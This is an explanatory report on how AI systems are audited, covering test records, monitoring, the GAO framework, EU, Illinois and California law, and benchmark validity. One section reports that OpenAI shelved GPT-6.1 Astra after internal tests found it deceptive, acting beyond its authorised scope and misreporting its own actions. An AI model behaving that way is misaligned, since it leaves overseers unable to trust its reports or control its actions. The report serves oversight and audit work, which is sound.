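# Audit questions about how an AI system was tested and how it is monitored in use

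## What an AI audit asks and who can demand answers

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports findings backed by evidence. Public bodies and companies use AI to sort job applications, screen benefit claims and pick out hospital patients for extra care, and a handful of companies build general-purpose models that people put to almost any use. In both cases, the auditor asks how the developer tested the system before release and how it is monitored afterwards.

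Most of the vocabulary comes from financial and public-sector auditing. The assessor asks the questions and may be a regulator, a public audit office or an independent firm. The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use, though one organisation can do both. European law calls the developer the "provider". A criterion is the rule, standard or promise against which the assessor judges the evidence. Without one, an assessor can describe a system but has no basis for finding fault with it. Evidence is whatever supports or weakens a finding, such as a test log, a contract, a database extract, interview notes or the result of the assessor's own test. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the audit's conclusion justifies, and auditors offer it at different levels.

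A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a claim form into a risk score. The system is the model together with everything around it: the data that feed it, the cut-off above which a score counts as high, the filters, the screen a member of staff looks at, and what that person does next. Even a flawless test of the model will not reveal that the cut-off is wrong or that staff treat every high score as proof of fraud.

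### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year. Of these, 2,000 have something wrong that would change the payment, and the other 98,000 are correct. The office (the deployer) buys an AI system from a vendor (the developer). The model scores each claim from 0 to 100, and the system flags every claim above a cut-off. Payment on a flagged claim waits until a caseworker has checked it.

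The system catches 80% of the wrong claims, or 1,600, and flags 5% of the correct ones, or 4,900. Only about 25% of the 6,500 flagged claims are wrong, so about three out of four people whose money stops had filed a correct claim, even though both rates look respectable. The system still meets the contract's pass mark, the result that the office and vendor agreed before the test and that the system must reach before release. It requires the system to catch at least 75% of wrong claims and flag no more than 6% of correct ones.

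### The ten questions

An assessor can cover most of the ground with ten questions. Six concern testing:

1. Is the version tested the version released? The vendor may have tested one model in March and delivered a retrained one in June, or run its tests at a cut-off of 70 when the office uses 60. The results then describe a system that nobody uses.
2. What use and what pass mark did the developer fix beforehand? A developer who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can pass anything. The intended use matters as much, because a system that did well at ranking claims for a caseworker's attention has passed no test as a ground for stopping payments.
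3. Do the tests measure the claim, and are there enough of them? If the vendor counted a claim as "wrong" whenever a caseworker had once queried it, the test measured resemblance to old queries. And catching eight wrong claims out of ten is thin support for a promise about 2,000.
4. For whom does the system fail? Say that 10,000 of the claims come from people writing in a second language, and that 9,800 of those are correct. The system could flag 15% of these (1,470 claims) and only 3.9% of everyone else's correct claims (3,430), and the overall rate would still be exactly 5%.
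5. Who tried to make it fail, and how hard? A dishonest claimant might discover which answers keep a score low. With a general-purpose model the worry may be a user who coaxes it into helping with a weapon.
6. Has an outsider repeated the results? The best case is someone whom the vendor does not control, working on data the vendor did not supply.

Four more concern monitoring, the continuing collection and review of data on a system in use:

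7. What does the deployer record in use, and would it reveal the failures that matter? The office checks only flagged claims. Its files therefore hold the 1,600 hits and the 4,900 false alarms, and no trace of the 400 wrong claims that slipped through.
8. What change triggers action? A redesigned form can alter the inputs (data drift), and a new benefit rule can alter what those inputs predict (model drift). Somebody has to decide in advance how far the numbers may move before the office steps in.
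9. What harm have people reported, and what goes unreported? A claimant who spent three weeks without money may have complained to a charity, or to nobody. An empty complaints file at the office is weak evidence that all is well.
10. Who can change or stop the system, and does anyone test it again after a change? The vendor may send an update over a weekend, and the office may have no way to refuse it or to go back.

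Question 1 comes first because, if the answer is no, the answers to the next five concern a different system, and even good ones are much less useful. Question 2 is the hardest to put to the developer of a general-purpose model. Such a model has no single intended use, so the assessor has to ask about particular uses or dangers one at a time.

### The GAO framework

Public auditors had their own list well before the current wave of laws. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published an accountability framework for AI systems in June 2021. The framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), groups 31 "key practices" under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The nine performance practices and five monitoring practices largely overlap with the ten questions.

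Four of the nine performance practices concern components. An organisation should catalogue the model and non-model parts of its system, define metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", assess each part against them, and check that the outputs suit the setting in which staff will use them. The other five concern the whole system: documenting the methods and results of assessment, defining system-level metrics, assessing performance and robustness, looking for bias and other social harm, and working out how humans will supervise the system. The split is useful in a case like the benefits office, where the vendor could answer the component questions alone but only the office knows what its caseworkers do with a flag.

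The monitoring practices start with a plan. The organisation then sets the range of data and model drift it will accept, and documents what monitoring finds and how it responds. The last two practices are to assess whether the system is still useful in its current setting and to decide under what conditions it may be extended to new uses. The final practice would apply to an office that bought a tool for housing claims and now wants to use it for disability claims.

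Each practice comes with questions for managers and auditors, and with procedures for answering them by collecting documents, carrying out reviews and interviewing people. For the practice on drift, an auditor at the benefits office would ask what range the office had set, request the monitoring plan and logs, check whether the figures had left the range and what happened next, and ask whoever chose the range to explain the reasons in an interview. A manager's assurance that "we keep an eye on it" would not be enough, because the procedure requires evidence the auditor can inspect.

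GAO built the list between February 2020 and June 2021. It held a two-day forum in September 2020 with experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups, reviewed the literature, and interviewed auditors, developers, lawyers and civil liberties advocates. GAO included a practice if at least two independent sources described it as important. It drew the questions from the forum, interviews and documents, and based the audit procedures on the types of evidence in the federal government's general auditing standards. Forum participants, including officials from three federal agencies and two inspectors general's offices, then reviewed the draft.

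GAO's method is a sound way to find out what experienced people agree on, but it does not test whether organisations that follow the practices have fewer failures, and GAO does not claim that it does. The practices also set no acceptable level of performance. An organisation must define its metrics and how much drift it will tolerate, but GAO gives no figure for how many correct claims a benefits office may flag or how many wrong ones it may miss. An auditor who follows the framework exactly can establish that the office chose a limit of 6% and kept to it, but needs a criterion from elsewhere to judge whether 6% was defensible.

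The practices also have gaps when compared with the ten questions. None of the five monitoring practices explicitly mentions complaints or reported harm, so none clearly matches question 9. None of the nine performance practices calls for an outsider to repeat the developer's tests, although the forum's participants wanted organisations to give third-party assessors their test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code.

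An auditor needs to ask about both the measure and the people affected, as a case retold by GAO shows. American health systems used a model to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers used health care spending as a proxy for need. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same level of need, so the model gave them lower risk scores and identified fewer of them for extra care, even though race was not an input. The model could have done well on a test of how accurately it predicted spending (question 3), and the problem emerged only when patients with the same score were compared by race (question 4).

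### Who can compel answers

The GAO framework is not legally binding. An assessor without legal power depends on the organisation's goodwill or a contract clause for answers, and GAO notes that vendors often keep the inner workings of their products secret for commercial reasons. The laws that change this are recent, and several of the most important duties have not yet taken effect.

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating credit, as well as certain tools that decide access to essential public services. The invented benefits office's system would very probably fall in that last group. Article 74 of the Act, as passed in 2024, entitles national market surveillance authorities to a high-risk system's documentation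 and the data sets used to train, validate and test it. They can also obtain source code, under stricter conditions. For general-purpose models, the Commission instead has the power to request documents and evaluate a model itself. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that amendments this year widened the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

Those amendments, made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also moved the dates. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to start. The new timetable below comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, and, for the two dates in 2030, from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

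| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans on particular practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans from the Omnibus; marking of AI-made content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
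| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in hiring and benefits (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of certain large EU-wide IT systems |

The entry for August 2030 matters to anyone auditing a public body. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest. A benefits office that installed its system in 2026 and left the design alone could therefore go almost four years before the high-risk duties applied to it. The exemption also gives the office a reason to put off a redesign, even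 one that would help claimants.

The criteria are also late. A provider that follows a "harmonised standard", a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had by then not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

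Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring outside audits of large AI developers. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an independent third party for an annual audit from 1 January 2028. The term covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the law applies to a few very large companies and not to benefits offices. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply. California and New York already required such developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but neither state requires an outside audit of whether they do it, as the law firm Cooley notes in its comparison of the three laws.

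Under the Act, the auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can still insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

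In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also set out the methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so state officials usually read a version the developer has edited. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to meet other legal duties, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

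Under the Act, the auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the developer's safety framework, transparency reports and public statements. Summaries of the Act tend to describe the audit too broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole law. The duty to report serious incidents to the state, with its own deadlines, is in Section 15. An auditor will look at how the framework deals with incidents, but the Act doesn't require a conclusion on whether the developer reported each one on time.

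Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Publicity and the use of a bad report in later lawsuits may matter more than the penalty. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests they review the role of legal privilege before the first audit.

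California has moved to regulate AI auditors. The governor and legislature completed two measures on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires an audit. The first is AB 1405, whose enacted text appears in *AB 1405* (2026), an entry in the news organisation CalMatters' database of state legislation. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. The enacted text bars auditors from taking a job with the company only during the audit, whereas an earlier version also barred it for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

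The most useful clause in AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available. Readers can then distinguish a clean finding from one based on what the company chose to show.

The second measure, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The same agency must publish the criteria for joining this category by 1 January 2028. The law does not require developers or deployers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the agency's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

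The bill was originally much stronger. Earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it once gave developers of certified models a legal presumption of reasonable care. A later draft created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. Both provisions were gone by September. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's article, somewhat overstates the two Californian laws by presenting them as establishing audit standards. The agency must convene working groups and consider existing standards, but it will mainly produce criteria for choosing auditors.

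CBS News reported on 15 September 2026, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, that a bipartisan bill was pending in Congress to require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, called the FRONTIER Act, which was the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. If a federal regime has audit and reporting rules equivalent to or stricter than those in Illinois, state officials can designate it, and a developer can then comply with the state act by complying with the federal rules.

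### Compliance and safety

An audit can show that a company followed its own rules or that a system is safe enough to use. The American laws are mostly about whether companies follow their own rules. In Illinois, the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. The Act lists the topics the framework must cover but sets none of the thresholds.

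Two developers might have equally capable models but different safety frameworks. One has promised to withhold any model that gives a novice measurable help towards a biological weapon, and the other only a model that could guide a novice through the whole process. If tests show that both models give measurable help but fall well short of guiding a novice through the whole process, the first developer would withhold its model and the second could release its own. An auditor could truthfully report that both had substantially complied with their frameworks.

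There is still a good case for auditing compliance, because the criteria are written down and an auditor can reach a verdict that another auditor would recognise. A company could realistically skip its own tests under commercial pressure, and a compliance audit is well suited to catching that. The Illinois audit also comes close to assessing the safeguards themselves in places, because the framework must describe how the developer reviews their adequacy and how it uses third parties to assess them. An auditor with the unredacted results may well notice that a test was weak. But the required conclusions concern deviations from Section 10, and a weak test that the framework allows is not necessarily a deviation. Cooley expects audits to involve "judgments about model safety", but the required conclusions do not include a verdict on safety.

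California similarly defines a "covered AI audit" as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. In June 2026 the draft of SB 813 still provided for "advanced safety standards" in addition to minimum compliance standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted text includes neither set of standards.

For the benefits office, a compliance audit is simple. The contract allowed the system to flag 6% of correct claims, and it flags 5%, so it passes. In a safety audit, the auditor would have to decide whether finding 1,600 wrong claims justifies stopping payments to 4,900 people who had done nothing wrong, and whether people writing in a second language are overrepresented among them. The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring that judgment, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level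 of accuracy. But assessors have little agreed guidance on whether 5% is appropriate, because most of the harmonised standards are unfinished.

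## What the developer's records show about testing

The first two of the ten questions are whether the version tested is the version released, and what use and pass mark the developer set beforehand. An assessor who arrives after release can run a new test, but it won't show what the developer knew on release day or what result would have stopped the release. To learn that, the assessor needs records the developer made at the time.

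### The records to ask for

The most important record is a test plan, dated before the results, in which the developer sets out the intended use, the test data, the measures and the pass mark. The benefits office's vendor, for example, would commit in its contract to a pass mark at a stated cut-off and on a stated set of claims. An early date proves that the vendor committed to the pass mark without knowing how the system would score, but not that the pass mark was sensible or the test valid.

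To match the tested version to the released one, the assessor needs identifiers for both. The usual identifier is a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The assessor must also match the cut-off, the filters and the standing instructions that a chatbot's developer gives the model before a user types anything, because these are usually stored outside the model file.

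Developers sometimes deliberately test a different version of a model from the one they release. For example, when they test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, they may use a version without its trained refusals, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. This is good practice if the developer records the difference and explains what the result implies for the released version.

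The raw results should include failed and repeated runs. Suppose the benefits system really flags 6.3% of correct claims, slightly above the limit of 6%, and the vendor tests it on 1,000 correct claims drawn at random. The system will pass by chance a little under 40% of the time. A vendor who draws a new sample after each failure, and tries up to five times, has about a 90% chance of getting a pass. An auditor would find nothing wrong in the log of the passing run, and could discover the earlier failures only from the other logs.

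A list of known limits shows what the developer knew. If the developer wrote in May that the system flags too many people writing in a second language, it can't claim in December that the problem was unforeseeable. An office that received the list can't claim it didn't know either. An empty list is a bad sign, since any serious round of testing finds some limits.

Finally, somebody with authority should have signed a release decision that lists the version, the results they had seen, any conditions and any objections from staff. The signature shows who accepted the remaining faults. The objections help the assessor decide where to look first, because the person who objected often knows which result was weakest.

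ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guidance document, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the configuration they tested, their methods, and the uncertainty and limitations of the results.

### Tracing one claim

Suppose a vendor claims on its website that its system "passed our safety tests". That claim is too vague to check. The assessor asks which tests, which version and what counted as passing, and the vendor answers that version 2.3 met the pass mark in the test plan of 3 February.

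The assessor starts with the test plan. If the vendor has none, "passed" has no fixed meaning, and the assessor can report only that the vendor ran tests and obtained certain scores. If the plan postdates the first results, the vendor may have fitted the pass mark to them. Here the results begin on 20 February, after the plan, but on 1 March somebody raised the limit on false flags from 5% to 6%. A change in the contract would be an innocent reason for the edit, but wanting to pass a first run that came in at 5.6% would not.

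The test log contains the hash for version 2.3, but the office runs version 2.4. The vendor says 2.4 only rearranges the caseworker's screen. If the model file has the same hash in both versions and the other settings haven't changed, the test results for how the system flags claims still apply to 2.4. The new screen could still change what caseworkers do with a flag, which the vendor never tested. If the model file differs, the statement on the website may be true, but it is about a system the office doesn't use.

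The assessor uses the raw logs to recalculate the headline figures from the individual claims and to count the runs. If the vendor hands over logs for only runs 1, 2 and 5, runs 3 and 4 may have crashed or missed the pass mark. Bills from the vendor's cloud provider can help show which happened. A job that stopped after 40 seconds probably crashed, whereas one that ran for the usual three hours probably produced a result that somebody chose not to keep.

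The last record is the release decision, which the head of product signed on 1 June. The vendor had delivered the system on 28 May, so the signature approved something that had already happened. Without a signed decision, the assessor would know even less. Someone might have weighed the results without recording it, or the system might have gone out because nobody stopped it.

A gap in the records isn't proof of misconduct, because small vendors lose files and a team can test carefully but document badly. Unless staff confirm that there was no plan, the assessor should write "we found no evidence of a plan" rather than "there was no plan". But the vendor made the claim about testing, so a gap it can't fill counts against that claim.

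### What the law makes developers record

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe its testing procedures, the data it used, and its metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. The documentation must include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". It must state the system's intended purpose, identify the version and its relation to earlier ones, explain why the performance metrics are appropriate, and describe the system's limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people. It must also contain a plan for monitoring the system after release.

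Annex IV covers most of the records an assessor would want. It requires "all test reports", which ought to include reports of failed tests. The pass mark comes from Article 9, which requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Annex IV is weakest on the release decision. The file includes a copy of the provider's signed declaration that the system conforms to the Act, but the Annex doesn't require a record of who argued against release.

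The file isn't public either. The provider must keep it for ten years and national authorities can demand it, but the Act gives claimants or journalists no general right to see it. The duty doesn't begin until December 2027 for hiring and benefits systems. Providers of general-purpose models follow a separate list in Annex XI, which includes evaluation strategies and results for the riskiest models.

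California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication instead. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card, the safety document that large developers already tend to publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

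Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the idea behind the law is for the state to trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering public bodies to verify the companies' claims. An outsider can verify little from the transparency report alone, because it contains a summary of results rather than a log, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish a dated plan, a hash or its failed runs. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator with legal powers could later compare the two.

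### What developers publish

Researchers have scored developers' public documents in several ways. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build general-purpose models on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

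The 13 companies scored about 41 points on average, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, the nearest public equivalent of a pass mark. All 13 published a change log, but six disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes question 1 harder to answer.

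The companies averaged 43% across seven indicators of monitoring after release, such as whether they disclose misuse incidents and summarise user feedback. IBM earned all seven points, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The overall average has fallen from 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several of the others stricter and scored a different set of companies.

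*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a company database. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information up to the end of 2025, and did not run any tests. They invited corrections but received substantive comments on only four agents. They wrote "none found" where they found no public information, and "none" only where absence was confirmed. Any audit report could usefully make the same distinction.

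The researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety fields. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information on outside testing. HubSpot reported that a security firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. Only four agents had a system card of their own. For the rest, question 1 remains open in a new form, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and planning as well as on the underlying model, and testing the model alone does not cover those. Twelve agents either gave users no way to track usage or only notified them when they hit a limit.

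*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) on chemical and biological weapons risk. Several cover records an assessor would demand. Under these criteria, developers should report the exact version they tested, the safeguards active at the time, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they registered in advance what would have changed their conclusion. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

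*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could respond. The paper counted 23 criteria because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as human or automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and no report met the other seven.

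None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the company would have reached the opposite conclusion. The missing conditions matter most for question 2, because without them a reader can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to state how such results would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

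The o3 report also shows why a plan should specify the exact form of a test. OpenAI used a virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which makes the test, ran a harder form in which the model must pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report alone would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio recommended the harder form only after the report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice.

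Other records have more basic gaps. The online dashboard *Evaluation Cards: A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* collects published benchmark results, and 78% of them lack at least one set-up detail that an outsider would need to re-run the test.

All these figures measure what developers publish, and a company can test thoroughly and publish nothing. The documents in the two indices and in the work by Reed and colleagues also predate SB 53, so disclosure may have improved since. But Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports they could find, and many developers probably published less. An assessor with legal powers can best use the figures to identify information that developers probably haven't published, and then demand it.

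### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

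Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

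If the account is right, the tests worked. Announcing that its next product is deceptive goes against a company's commercial interest, which makes the account more believable. But the public evidence is limited. The articles all rely on one newspaper's reporting and one company's statements, so they don't independently confirm the account. An outsider can't rule out a more ordinary explanation, such as a model that cost too much to run.

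An outsider would need the written definitions of the two evaluations and the thresholds, all dated before the results, to settle the question. A comparison with the predecessor doesn't show whether OpenAI set a fixed limit or only required the new model to be no worse. The outsider would also need hashes for both models, proof that OpenAI tested them under the same conditions, the transcripts and scores from every run, and a record of the decision showing its date, who signed it and any dissent. Messages in which product staff argued for going ahead would be more convincing than a polished memo.

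OpenAI's safety overview of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which implies that staff can't use a model until it passes. If OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.1 Astra, it should also have a dated result from before staff began using the model. An assessor would ask whether the model passed then and failed later, and whether staff still use it.

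SB 53 wouldn't help much because it requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. A developer that shelves a model doesn't have to publish one, so the public is least likely to see the most important tests, which are the ones a model failed.

### Records written after the fact

Record-keeping in regulated industries often becomes a formality. A team under deadline might test informally, ship the product and write the test plan the week before the audit. If assessors demand more documents, they may get them without any improvement in the testing.

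A date typed at the top of a test plan proves almost nothing about when the plan was written. Dates that the author doesn't control are better evidence. Version-control software records every edit, but an engineer can set the date on their own machine, so the server's log of when the file arrived is more reliable. An email sending the plan to the customer is better still, because the customer has a copy. A developer that wants to keep its plan secret can publish the plan's hash before testing and show the assessor the plan afterwards. If the hash matches, the plan hasn't changed since the hash was published. Backdated plans also tend to contain slips, such as a reference to test data delivered a month after the plan's stated date.

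Interviews can also reveal that nobody used a genuine test plan. GAO's procedures already combine documents with interviews. The assessor can ask engineers separately, without the file in front of them, what result would have stopped the release and who would have made that decision. If three engineers give three different pass marks, the plan probably didn't guide the work, though staff may also be afraid to speak or may have forgotten.

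Both methods work better for someone already inside the company. Internal audit checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and financial firms have long had internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models could do the same. Internal auditors could examine the tests themselves, the surrounding systems such as logging and access controls, and the company's governance, including its release gates, where somebody must approve a model before it goes further.

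The main advantage of internal auditing is timing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual outside audit might not examine a release decision until three more models have come out. An internal auditor could collect the test plan on the day the team writes it, which would make it hard to backdate. Gomez and colleagues also judge that findings about a model's behaviour become outdated quickly, because models and the attacks on them change, while findings about who can approve a release stay valid longer.

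In-house auditors are less independent because the company they audit pays them. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives them graded access to sensitive material. They propose this design but do not study one in practice. They found little evidence that checks at these companies yet extend beyond particular technical claims to governance or to compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models pushes companies in that direction by requiring signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk processes, though signatories can choose who does the work.

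## What test results can and cannot prove

A developer's records can show which version it tested and what pass mark it had set, but even perfect records don't show that the test was good. To judge what the scores prove, an assessor also has to ask whether the tests measure what the developer claims and include enough cases (question 3), and for whom the system fails (question 4).

### Whether the test measures the claim

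Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly, so they infer them from evidence such as answers to a questionnaire. A developer that calls its model "safe" or "good at reasoning" has the same problem. It has to choose tasks that stand in for the quality, decide how to score them, and explain why a high score supports the claim.

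The test at the benefits office depends on the vendor's labels, which mark each test claim as correct or wrong. If the labels come from caseworkers' old queries, an assessor can check them by having experienced caseworkers who haven't seen the old decisions review 200 of the test claims. If these reviewers find nothing wrong with half of the claims labelled as wrong, the assessor can't rely on the reported 80% catch rate.

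Even with sound labels, the vendor can pick a measure that makes the system look better than it is. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system sorts correctly, is a bad choice here. In a normal year the system catches 1,600 wrong claims and leaves 93,100 correct ones alone, so its accuracy is 94.7%. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, but its accuracy would be 98% because it would leave all 98,000 correct claims alone.

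Developers of general-purpose models rely heavily on benchmarks, but the case for many of them is weak. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, to 2,189. A language model then screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

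About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An assessor who reads that model A beat model B by two points therefore often has no published basis for ruling out chance.

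Some of these percentages are less reliable than others, because deciding whether a definition is contested takes more judgment than checking whether a paper contains a statistical test. Two reviewers separately assessed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which an assessor of a frontier model will often encounter.

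### Whether the test cases resemble real use

Benchmark authors often use whatever questions are readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers. About 12% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed consisted entirely of ready-made material. Only 17% used any random sampling, which means defining the range of possible tasks and then drawing from it by chance.

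The benefits vendor could make a similar mistake by testing its system on 500 made-up claims with one clear error in each. Real claims have missing pages and illegible dates, and some contain two errors that cancel out. A random sample of the office's own recent claims would be a much better test set, although it can't include claims made on next year's form.

The meaning of a good test score also depends on the scale of use. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) imagines a casino that compares every visitor with photos of 500 known cheats. The software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. But each visitor goes through 500 comparisons, so about 1 visitor in 2,000 triggers a false alarm, and a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would get about five false alarms daily.

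### Test items in the training data

If test items leak into a language model's training data, the model may score well by recalling answers that it couldn't have worked out. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are available together with their answers. Bean and colleagues consider such leaks likely even when developers act in good faith. They point to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which probably means that the original ones had leaked.

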